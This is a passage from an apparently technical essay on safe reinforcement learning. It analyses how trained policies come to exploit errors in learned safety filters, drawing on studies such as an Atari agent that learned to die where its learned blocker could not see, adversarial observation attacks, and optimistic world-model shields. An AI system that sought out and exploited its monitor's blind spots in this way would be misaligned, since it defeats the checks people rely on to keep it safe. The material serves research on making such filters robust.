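Before any perturbation, all six policies had a mean cost below the limit, and the Car-Run policy's was close to zero. So these policies were not where the optimal policy would be according to Lemma 2. But a car can drive just below the speed limit for a whole episode at no cost, and this one seems to have done so, because its reward rose only 11%, from 561 to 625, when its cost rose from 0.16 to 184. The reward mostly measures distance covered, so the car probably needed to go only about a tenth faster to break the speed limit at nearly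 every step.

Policies from other algorithms roughly fit this explanation. On the same task, FOCOPS and CVPO policies earned less reward without perturbation (509 and 530), and their costs under the cost-maximising attack were 27 and 23. The algorithms differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the extra cost from perturbing a single observation:

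2LεC(p + γ/(1 − γ)).

Here L measures how sharply the policy's actions change with its observations, ε is the size of the perturbation, C is the highest possible cost of a step, and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. They take p as a reason for a safe policy to stay away from unsafe states. However, p cannot exceed 1, and the other term in the bracket is 199 with their γ of 0.995. Staying away therefore lowers the bound by at most half a per cent, so the evidence for exposure has to come from the experiments.

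Some of the damage in those experiments may come from the sensitivity of neural networks, which can react sharply to a tiny change in input even far from the edge. The experiments can't rule this out, because nobody measured how far each policy was from the edge when the attacks succeeded.

### Training on perturbed observations

Liu and colleagues then trained new policies on observations that the attacks had perturbed. The Car-Run policy trained against the cost-maximising attack had a cost of 0.00 under that attack. It earned a reward of 553 under attack and 506 without perturbation, about 10% less than the 561 that the original policy earned without perturbation. The new policy seems to have learned to drive slowly enough that the attack could not push it over the speed limit.

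In all six tasks, the policies trained against this attack stayed below the cost limit when tested against it. They lost between 10% (Car-Run) and 56% (Drone-Circle) of their reward.

Against the reward-maximising attack, the same policies exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks. The cost-maximising attack should in theory cause at least as much cost as any other, but the practical version relies on a learned estimate of future cost and evidently misses the worst perturbations. The costs in the table are therefore lower bounds on the cost a perturbation of that size can cause.

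Training on random noise sacrificed much less reward. In Car-Run it reduced the reward by less than 1% and cut the cost under random noise from 16.66 to 1.00. It kept the cost under random noise below the limit in five of the six tasks. It helped unevenly against the directed attacks. Under the cost-maximising attack, the cost fell from 79 to 0.04 in Drone-Run, stayed at 184 in Car-Run and rose from 39 to 71 in Car-Circle. The reward-maximising attack still pushed the cost well above the limit in all six tasks. A policy can thus learn to tolerate random errors and remain vulnerable to errors of the same size that occur where they do the most harm.

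### A safety critic with and without a physics model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) comes closer to testing a filter's model, using a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers trained a critic to predict whether the robot would get through the next several steps without a failure that ends the episode, such as a fall. Their filter applies a step-by-step form of the barrier condition, with a gain of 0.5, to the predicted safety. By the same algebra as for the cart, a constant error in each one-step prediction would make the safety value settle below the threshold by twice the error.

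The filter has to estimate how an action will change the predicted safety, and Ju and colleagues compared two ways to do this. The first runs the simulator's standard physics, called the nominal model, forward by one step and applies the critic to the resulting state. The nominal model doesn't include the pushes and other disturbances that the robot meets. The second has no physics model, and its critic takes both the state and the action as input and learns from recorded outcomes.

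Ju and colleagues trained both versions on flat ground and tested them on flat and uneven ground, with five random seeds. When random pushes hit the robot, the version without the physics model had the higher success rate. With noise in the robot's actions, the version without the physics model was slightly better when noise was rare, and the version with it was better when noise was frequent. They suggest that a critic that takes the action as an input is more sensitive to noise in it. The results appear only as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. The two critics also differ in their inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the error in the physics model.

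One recorded run shows such an error, with the robot on uneven ground under strong pushes. For about 15 steps, the physics model predicted that the safety score would fall to around 0.5, the filter's threshold, but the states the robot actually reached scored near 1. The filter therefore corrected actions that needed no correction. Ju and colleagues add that an error in the opposite direction could make the filter miss a real failure, but their example does not show this.

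The paper does report false permits for the version without the physics model. The critic rated 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground, which was not part of its training. The share of safe episodes it rated as unsafe fell slightly, from 7% to 6%. False permits rose even though the filter gives extra weight to the most pessimistic of its five critics. These figures need some caution because the paper also reports overall accuracies of about 60%, which are hard to reconcile with such low error rates.

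### Cautious errors and slight violations

If a model's errors are unbiased, half of them are on the cautious side. One might argue that these errors are harmless, so exposure is only half as serious as it looks.

This is mostly right for a single cautious error. If the car's tyres had delivered 9 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it would have stopped 2.8 m from the wall and lost a little reward. But spare distance on one stop doesn't reduce the missing distance on another, so the average missing distance at the edge is 0.40σ even though the average error is zero.

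In Car-Run, Liu and colleagues compared a reward-maximising attack with a reward-minimising one, using perturbations of the same size. The maximising attack raised the car's reward by 64 points and increased the cost from 0.16 to 184. The minimising attack lowered the reward by 64 points, to 497, and reduced the cost to 0.

Cautious errors can also do harm. Ju and colleagues varied how far ahead their critic looked. Looking 50 steps ahead tended to work worse than looking 25, and they report that an overcautious filter interfered so often that it could lower the robot's success rate. A robot in mid-stride may need the action that the filter blocks. If every error is cautious, as when the model covers everything the real system can do, the policy is no longer exposed to false permits.

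Another objection is that a slight violation may not matter. The car that is 10 cm short of its stopping distance hits the wall at about walking pace. Its energy at impact is proportional to the missing distance, so small errors do little damage. The objection also partly applies to the most striking number in Liu and colleagues' results. The cost of 184 is a count of violations, regardless of their size, and a car that exceeds a speed limit by a few per cent may be in no danger.

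Whether a slight violation is harmless depends on what lies beyond the edge. If the cart on the loading dock goes 10 cm too far, it falls off. Ju and colleagues point out that when a walking robot slightly scuffs its foot, the scuff may violate no constraint at the time but still leave the robot unable to recover several steps later.

Engineers can also easily use up a tolerance for slight violations. If they learn that stopping 10 cm too late does no harm, they have a reason to relax the limit by 10 cm, because the filter will then interfere less and the policy will collect more reward. The policy then moves to the new edge, where stopping another 10 cm too late may do harm.

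## How a learning agent finds the errors

The car with worn tyres hit the wall because its filter was wrong about the one action that the reward favoured. Most learning agents have many ways to earn more reward, and a filter will be wrong about some of them. During training, the agent tries these options and keeps the ones that increase its reward. Selection is the further harm caused when optimisation favours actions that the filter wrongly permits.

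Selection depends on the largest errors the agent can reach, which may be much bigger than the typical errors that exposure depends on.

### Forty routes through a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse robot can choose among 40 routes to the loading bay. Twenty are quick but unsafe, because the robot could not stop in time if a person stepped out. The other twenty are slower and safe. The reward counts deliveries per hour, and people step out so rarely that the danger hardly affects it.

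The filter estimates how safe each route is. Its errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and they are independent across routes. Every quick route is truly 1σ beyond the limit, and every slow one is 1σ inside it.

Any particular quick route passes the filter with a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one of the twenty passes is

1 − (1 − 0.16)²⁰ ≈ 97%.

On average, the filter permits 3.2 quick routes and 16.8 slow ones, so an inspector who picked permitted routes at random would find 16% of them unsafe. The trained robot uses the same filter but takes the quickest permitted route, which is unsafe 97% of the time.

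Even four quick routes would give the robot a 50% chance of finding one that the filter wrongly permits. With enough routes, it can also find errors that seem negligible for any single route, just as a tiny chance of a violation on each run adds up over a thousand runs. If the more dangerous routes are also quicker, the robot will prefer the most dangerous one that the filter permits.

### Why no intent is needed

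The robot can find the filter's errors without any information that a filter exists. Common training methods make an action more likely if it brought more reward than usual, and less likely if it brought less. When the filter refuses a quick route and substitutes a slow one, the robot receives the slow route's reward. When the filter wrongly permits a quick route, the robot makes more deliveries, and training makes that route more likely. Training therefore reinforces exactly those of the twenty unsafe routes that the filter wrongly permits.

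Random exploration is enough to find the filter's errors. If the robot picks a route at random on one trip in a hundred, it tries each of the 40 routes about five times in 20,000 trips. The chance that it never tries a particular route is less than 1%.

Training leads the agent to the filter's errors only if the resulting harm doesn't reduce its reward much. If every unsafe trip ended in a collision that stopped deliveries for the day, training would steer the robot away from the quick routes, including those the filter permits. Training therefore favours the false permits whose harm is left out of the reward or even increases it.

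The errors also have to persist. If the filter's error on each route changed from trip to trip, the robot could not learn which route gets through. It could still propose a quick route on every trip, since a refusal carries no penalty, and 16% of its trips would be unsafe. If it could propose again after each refusal, twenty attempts per trip would bring the figure back to 97%.

### When the errors are correlated

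A filter's errors are rarely independent, because many of its predictions may use the same sensor or the same estimate of the floor's grip. If all twenty errors are identical, the filter permits either all of the quick routes or none, and the chance that the robot finds a permitted one falls to 16%. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 65%.

The average number of quick routes that pass the filter is 3.2 in every case. Correlation between the errors only changes how those routes cluster. The robot needs just one, so it gains most when the errors are scattered. A filter with a single wrong value for tyre grip gives the agent little to search for, and the harm it causes comes mostly from exposure. A filter with many small, unrelated errors may look better on average and still give the agent more to find.

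Correlation between the errors of two filters that check the same routes has the opposite effect. If their errors are independent, a quick route has a 2.5% chance of passing both, and the chance that at least one of the twenty passes both is 40%. If the second filter makes the same mistakes as the first, that chance stays at 97%.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a closely related effect in business planning. A manager estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average turn out worse than estimated.

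*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best project, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The estimates are unbiased, so the best project's overestimate averages zero, and the chosen project's must therefore average zero or more.

For projects of equal true value with independent, normally distributed errors, the average disappointment is 0.85σ with three projects and 1.54σ with ten. Each additional project increases it by less than the one before. The disappointment is smaller when the projects' true values differ, because the manager is then more likely to pick the best one. For three projects whose true values are 1σ apart, it is 0.54σ. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this from the 0.22σ they first reported, which came from an error in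 their simulation.

The manager maximises the estimate itself, whereas an agent behind a filter maximises reward and only needs the estimate to pass a threshold. Choosing an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold also leads to systematic overvaluation, which Marks (2013) named the satisficer's curse.

The filter's errors average zero over all routes in the warehouse. Over the quick routes that pass, they average 1.5σ toward permitting the route, because a smaller error would not have let it through. The filter estimates that these routes are about 0.5σ inside the limit on average, but they are actually 1σ outside it.

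Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, which removes the bias if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply those probabilities. For a filter, that means knowing how many of the options a policy might find are unsafe before the policy has found them.

### Cost estimates that come out too low

The optimizer's curse also applies in constrained reinforcement learning, where a critic estimates future cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces many constraint violations during training to critics that underestimate this cost.

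When a policy exceeds its cost limit, the algorithm moves it towards actions with a lower estimated cost. Some of those actions do have a lower cost, but for others the critic's estimate is too low. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. If the errors are independent, the lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. The critic is unbiased on each action, but its estimate for the chosen action is 1 too low on average.

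Such errors can accumulate, because the critic learns the cost of a state partly from its own estimate for the next state. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Gao and colleagues use, a shortfall of 0.01 at every step would add up to about 1. The bound on the ProSh filter's extra cost assumes the worst case, a critic that errs towards permission at every step. Selection makes that assumption more plausible than it would be if the errors were random.

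Gao and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the same policy. They found that the critic consistently underestimated the cost during training, both in constrained policy optimisation and in the PID version of the multiplier method.

Their own method, MICE, stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. It adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them and adjusts that cost according to whether the critic's estimates have been too low or too high. They tested it on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, using six random seeds and ten million training steps. Four tasks involved steering a robot round hazards or within boundaries, and the other four rewarded running but limited speed. MICE brought the average bias close to zero and reduced violations, with rewards similar to or better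 than those of the methods they compared it with.

They also trained two critics and used the higher of the two estimates, adapting a standard remedy for overestimated rewards. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the rest to correlation between the two networks, which would make the second critic a poor check on the first because both would tend to make the same mistakes.

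*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) warns that methods which alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier are highly susceptible to errors in the estimated cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Spaan and Kooij, 2026) attributes violations in methods that reuse old data to both underestimated cost and exploration that ignores cost.

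Selection may not explain all of the bias that Gao and colleagues measured. A new critic typically starts with estimates near zero, and its estimates can lag behind when the policy's true cost is rising. Either effect would produce low estimates even without selection. MICE and the paired critics both raise the estimates whatever the cause of the bias, so their success doesn't show how much of it comes from selection.

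Part of MICE's benefit may also come from caution. The paper's bound on the next policy's cost subtracts the total extra cost from the limit, which has the same effect as a stricter limit. But one experiment suggests that caution alone doesn't explain the results. When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant, the policies earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3. Raising the cost estimate everywhere therefore did not make the policy safer as reliably as raising it near known hazards did.

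### How many tests an optimiser can pass

Engineers often tune a controller until it passes a large set of test cases. Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008) works out how far to trust such a result. In their scenario approach, the designer draws N random cases, each imposing a constraint, and finds the best design that satisfies all N. The violation probability is the chance that this design fails on a new case.

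For a convex problem with d decision variables, they prove that

P(violation probability > ε) ≤ Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. Integrating the right-hand side over ε from 0 to 1 gives a bound on the average: each of the d terms contributes 1/(N + 1), so the expected violation probability is at most

d/(N + 1).

With 999 cases, that is 1% for 10 decision variables and 10% for 100.

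One of their examples shows where the formula comes from. The example is the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains 1,650 random points on a sheet of paper. Three numbers describe the strip (its slope, height and width), and three of the points determine it. A new random point falls outside the strip only if it would be one of the three points that determine the strip around all 1,651. Every point is equally likely to be one of those three, so the chance is 3/1,651, or about 0.2%. In general, at most d cases determine the best design, and the design only just satisfies each of them.

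The bound is exact for some problems, including the strip, so the 10% is not just a cautious estimate. That is high for a design that has passed 999 tests. A design fixed in advance with a 10% violation probability would have only about a 2 in 10⁴⁶ chance of passing 999 independent tests. The optimised design passes them all because the optimiser used those tests to choose it, and each additional variable gives the optimiser another way to fit the tests without making the design safer elsewhere.

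The theorem assumes that the objective and constraints are convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. The sampled cases must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and new cases must come from that distribution too. Some design must also satisfy all the sampled cases. Campi and Garatti first assume that the best design is unique, then show that a rule for breaking ties is enough.

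A neural network policy breaks the first assumption, and its own behaviour can change which cases it meets. Even if the formula applied, it would give little information about such a policy. The networks that Gao and colleagues trained have two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. With d = 4,096, the bound exceeds 100% for 999 cases, and bringing it down to 1% would take about 410,000. This is only a rough guide, since far fewer cases than weights may determine the trained network, and the theorem offers no way to know that in advance.

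### Road Runner and the top right corner

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) saw a learning agent find a gap in a learned filter. They trained agents on three Atari games and counted one outcome in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

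For the first four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of the slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions, and it supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. They set its threshold to block some safe actions rather than miss dangerous ones. Whenever the human or the Blocker stopped an action, the agent received a penalty.

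Unsupervised agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Agents supervised by the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

In the game Road Runner, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. Agents learning the game often discover that they can score more by dying at the right moment on the first level. They then replay part of that level, where they earn more points than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. An agent that is forbidden to die on the first level therefore still has an incentive to die there.

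With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent began to move along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The bird looks different in that corner, and Saunders and colleagues presume that this is why the Blocker missed the danger.

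"Trial without Error" describes the agent's exploration as a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The penalties also helped the agent find these errors, because it lost reward for a death that the Blocker detected in time and earned the extra points for one that the Blocker missed. In preliminary experiments, agents had found other errors in an even earlier Blocker.

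Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames they had trained the Blocker on, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The average death rates were as follows.

| Supervision in Road Runner | Deaths per frame | Frames per death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The early Blocker's average failure rate of 0.002 combines a long period with few or no failures and a later period with a much higher rate. Anyone who had tested it after ten million frames would have thought its failure rate was far below 0.002.

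The researchers also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain from a catastrophe, yet the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it received no more penalties, and with further training it gradually forgot to stay away. An agent that kept learning still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. When the researchers switched learning off and made the agent always take its most probable action, the attempts stopped.

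Human supervision was also slow. In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one catastrophe in every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took about four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid catastrophes attempted one about every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days.

### Was the Blocker simply poor?

The 20 minutes of label corrections suggest a simpler explanation for the deaths than selection. The Blocker had learned from wrong labels, so it made mistakes, and the agent died. Better labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

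But a poor filter alone should let deaths through at a roughly steady rate from the beginning. The early Blocker let few through for 16 million frames and then failed almost completely, because the policy had changed. The Blocker's weights were the same throughout.

The earlier part of the run suggests that the agent kept returning to the corner because the Blocker's failures there raised its reward, not because it had drifted there for some unrelated reason. The death rate had already jumped a few times before the 16-million-frame mark, which means the Blocker had other gaps. During those jumps the agent's reward fell, and the deaths became rare again. The corner deaths raised the reward and continued, as expected if training selects for the errors that increase reward.

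Both explanations are therefore partly right. The wrong labels created the gaps, and correcting the labels left fewer gaps for the agent to find. The reward determined which gap the agent used and how often.

The results in Pong fit this account. Saunders and colleagues applied the Pong Blocker to agents with different designs, including one they had previously trained on a modified game to seek out the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped every attempt. The catastrophe in Pong depends only on the paddle's position, so 120 examples were enough to train a Blocker in which none of these agents found a gap. However, the zone-seeking agent was a weaker test than an agent trained against the filter, because it had learned its behaviour before the Blocker was applied and had not learned from experience which attempts get past. The Road Runner agent had no initial tendency to seek death, but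 it had millions of frames in which to learn which deaths went unblocked.

A cleaner experiment would keep the early Blocker but change the game so that dying earns no extra points. The corner deaths should then become rare if selection caused them, but continue if the filter was simply poor.

Economists face a similar problem when projects disappoint, because the original estimates may have been optimistic or the selection may have favoured overestimated projects. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) build models that estimate how much each contributes. For a safety filter, a first step would be to measure how often it permits unsafe actions, first in a random sample and then among those a trained policy proposes. In the warehouse, the first figure is 16%. If the filter permits any quick route at all, the second is close to 100%, because the trained robot has stopped proposing routes that the filter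 refuses.

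## How the policy leaves the data the filter was tested on

Engineers often test a filter before they know which policy it will supervise. The trained policy then encounters a different mix of cases than the tests did. In the warehouse, the mix changed because the robot delivered faster on routes that the filter wrongly permitted. But a policy can encounter far more of the filter's errors than engineers would expect from the tests, even if those errors don't increase its reward.

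### A sixty-fold increase

Suppose engineers test a filter on 10,000 state-action pairs, and it wrongly permits 10 of them, or 0.1%. All 10 errors lie in a narrow band just inside the edge of the permitted region. The band holds 100 of the test pairs, or 1%, so the error rate inside it is 10%.

After training, the policy spends 60% of its time in the band. If its actions there resemble the test cases from the band, the filter wrongly permits 0.6 × 10% = 6% of all the policy's actions. That is sixty times the tested rate, even though the filter and the surroundings are the same. The share of time near the edge can be higher than 60%. The cart that kept pushing against its barrier filter spent about 85% of a minute within 10 cm of the edge.

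In symbols, let d(s, a) be the share of cases in which the state is s and the action is a, and let e(s, a) be 1 if the filter wrongly permits that action and 0 otherwise. The rate of false permits is then

Σ d(s, a) e(s, a).

The supervised policy produces shares d that differ from those in the tests. This change in d is called policy-induced shift. The errors e stay the same.

A larger test of the same kind would only measure the 0.1% error rate more precisely. A smaller one could miss the problem, since 1,000 cases have a 37% chance of containing no errors. The engineers could have predicted the 6% from their original results if they had recorded how far each error was from the edge and known how much time the policy would spend near the edge.

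### Shift, selection and outside change

New terrain, bad weather or worn tyres change which actions are unsafe. This alters e and can make a filter fail even if the policy behaves exactly as before.

Like policy-induced shift, selection changes d, but it does so because the policy gets more reward where the filter errs. In the example above, the policy goes to the band because the reward rises towards the edge, and it would go there even if the filter were perfect. Engineers can tell the two apart by measuring the error rate inside the band. If 10% of the policy's actions there are false permits, as in the tests, shift explains the whole increase in the overall error rate. If 25% are, the overall rate is 15%, and the policy has probably also learned where in the band the filter makes mistakes.

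The policy would be exposed to the filter's errors even if the engineers had tested the filter only in the band and knew about the 10%. Distribution shift also makes the test result misleading.

The filter contributes to the shift. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a paper on robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input, points out that each intervention changes the next state. A series of interventions can therefore lead the robot to states that its training demonstrations never covered. The states it visits depend on the policy, the filter and the environment together, so engineers usually can't predict them.

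### DAgger and performative prediction

Researchers in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert, met a similar problem earlier. A car that copies a human driver makes a small steering error and drifts to a part of the lane where the human never drove. It has no examples to copy there, so it makes a larger error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the learner's own policy, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains the policy.

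Engineers could improve a filter in the same way by running the current policy, finding out which permitted actions were unsafe, and retraining the filter on them. But DAgger lets the learner carry out its own actions, including the bad ones that a filter is supposed to prevent. Someone must also be able to tell which actions were unsafe.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the data they are about. For example, if a bank publishes how it scores loans, applicants will soon adapt to the score. Retraining on the new applicants changes the score, which changes the applicants again. Repeated retraining can settle on a model that best fits the data its own use produces, provided the data change little enough in response to each change in the model. A safety filter is in the same position as the bank, because moving the filter's edge changes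 what the policy does and therefore which cases the filter handles next.

### Missing data from beyond the edge

A working filter also limits what anyone can learn about its errors, because most of the data come from actions it permits. When it blocks a safe action, nobody sees that the action would have been safe. People may discover that it permitted an unsafe action, but only through an accident or a near miss.

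*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) notes that its filtered agents rarely visit states beyond the safety limit. The method therefore constructs such states, with agents close to a wall or another agent and moving towards it, and records the filter's output for each. This adds examples without any collisions. However, because the outputs come from the filter, they can teach a policy to imitate it but can't reveal where it is wrong.

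An experiment with a simulated car shows how much the missing data can matter. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained filters for a car that moves at constant speed and must steer round a circular obstacle. Most of the data came from 1,000 drives that used a random policy with a perfect filter. The car steered at random until it reached the boundary of the true safe set, where it took only safe actions.

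The researchers then added drives with no such protection and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones. Without any unprotected drives, an ordinary learned filter scored 50%, the same as chance. Its score rose to 79% with 10 such drives, dipped to 75% with 100, and reached 97% with 500. The experiment limited the data in the same way that filtering does, but no policy trained against these filters, so the results show the effect of limited data and not of a policy that changes during training.

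### Shields that learn their model during training

If the filter's data comes from the agent's own experience, the policy and the filter shape each other. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied this loop in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield starts with a map of which states can follow which, but not the probabilities. It counts how often each transition occurs as the agent explores, and every 1,000 episodes it recomputes which actions to allow.

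Counts from a few tries are unreliable, so the shield uses a range for each probability. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% figure and allows it. Brorholt and colleagues' default was a robust shield that requires a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it permits the actions whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best.

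Experiments on five small simulated tasks, with 100 repetitions each, compared the learned shield with a fully informed one that uses the true probabilities. In most tasks, both shields led to about the same number of safety violations during training. But the agent often earned less reward with the learned shield. In one task, Gravity, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are more dangerous.

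| Shield in Gravity | Mean reward | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Fully informed | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned during training | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The learned shield cannot distinguish actions known to be risky from actions the agent has hardly tried. It blocks both, so the agent gets no further chance to try the second kind.

To break this cycle, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick at random from all actions. When they restricted these random picks to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some tasks the restriction did not significantly change the reward, because the first route was good enough. In Gravity, and in a task where an ant must get past a predator, the agent missed more promising routes.

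In an episode of 100 steps, about five actions are unshielded picks, which bypass the safety check. That is acceptable in simulation, but few operators would allow it on a real aircraft.

The cycle can also make the final policy less safe. In one task, the agent's aircraft must keep its distance from a plane that changes altitude at random. The learned shield assumes the worst about every probability, yet it produced a slightly riskier policy than the fully informed shield did. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent visited profitable states more often, which narrowed the probability ranges there and made those states look safer than rarely visited ones. Because of the policy's own visits, the shield then kept the agent on its first route, even if a safer one existed.

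Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In the ant task, the final policy had a 9.7% chance of an unsafe episode when the shield was updated every 250 episodes, against 4.5% when it was updated every 1,000. The policy trained with more frequent updates also earned much less reward. In Gravity, more frequent updates lowered the chance of an unsafe episode from 3.9% to zero, but the resulting policy's mean reward was negative.

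### When a learned world model is too optimistic

Brorholt and colleagues' tasks have at most 2,000 states, so a shield can count what happens in each. A robot that works from camera images needs something else. A world model is a neural network that compresses the images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. Researchers then train a safety value V on the model's predictions. Apart from a discount factor,

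V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z is the latent state, ℓ(z) is negative if z is a failure, and z′ is the predicted next state after action a. V is negative if the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter passes a command if V at the predicted next state is above a small threshold. Otherwise, a learned backup policy takes over.

The maximum in this formula creates an optimizer's curse inside the filter, because the action with the best predicted outcome may be one whose outcome the model gets wrong. In an example from Seo and colleagues, the training images never show the car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives in, the predicted car jumps out to a safe place, so V counts driving into the region as an escape.

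A false escape delays the intervention, because the filter doesn't step in while the model predicts that some action can still avoid failure. The braking car's filter also stepped in too late, because its model overestimated how well the brakes worked.

Seo and colleagues reduce the optimism by training several extra networks to predict the next latent state. Where the networks disagree strongly, the model probably lacks data, and the filter counts the predicted step as a failure. The backup policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. In the car experiment without unprotected drives, this raised balanced accuracy from 50% to 84%.

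The researchers also tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model learned from 3,000 runs of a policy called Dreamer, which the filter then supervised. They also tested a diffusion policy, which had learned from 200 safe runs and supplied none of the world model's data. They then tested both policies again with blocks of varying size, weight and friction. The table shows the share of runs that failed.

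| Policy and blocks | No filter | Ordinary world-model filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, standard | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Diffusion, standard | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Dreamer, varied | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Diffusion, varied | 58% | 62% | 31% |

With the standard blocks, the ordinary filter reduced failures for the policy that had supplied its data, but failures rose when it supervised the other policy. Policy-induced shift would produce this pattern, but another possible cause is that a policy that has learned only from safe runs may cope badly when a filter interrupts it. The varied blocks would be an outside change if the world model had never seen them, but the paper doesn't specify whether it had.

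The uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures in every row, partly because it sometimes stopped the robot from finishing. With the diffusion policy and standard blocks, 28% of runs under this filter ended in neither success nor failure, compared with 7% under the ordinary filter.

On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and 8% with theirs. Recorded commands can't adapt to a filter, so this difference shows how well the filters work with limited data, but not how well they work when the policy changes.

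### Wrong predictions without disagreement

Several networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictions of the networks in Seo and colleagues' filter kept agreeing until the car hit an obstacle. An ordinary world-model filter also failed, and so did ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold when the safety value differs from its training target.

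Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the camera images a moment later. They use recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius. The radius, which has a fixed maximum, tends to grow when errors exceed it and shrink when they don't. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time.

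The slippery zone tests the filter against a change imposed from outside. A second task, in which a simulated robot arm must put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, also tests it against the ordinary errors of a trained model. In one such run, the ordinary filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save, while Cao and Bansal's filter intervened early enough. Over many runs without added disturbances, their filter had the fewest failures of the methods compared and a similar success rate.

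They then disturbed the system by delaying the images or changing the world model's time step. Seo and colleagues' filter now failed least often, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often and failed far less often than the ordinary filter and ACoFi.

The researchers tested four filters on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each filter in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When the images were ten steps old, or about two thirds of a second, the researchers' own filter rescued twice as many failed recordings as the best competing filter.

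None of these policies was trained with the filter in place, so the results cover wrong models and outside change but not shift caused by the policy itself. The method is also reactive, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge. It would have little warning in the case of the car with worn tyres, because the model predicts the car's motion correctly while it cruises. The first error appears when the car brakes, and by then it may be too late to stop.

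The statistical guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the runs used to set the maximum radius. Filtering can break this assumption, because the earlier runs may not contain the recovery manoeuvres that the filter causes.

### Retesting on the current policy

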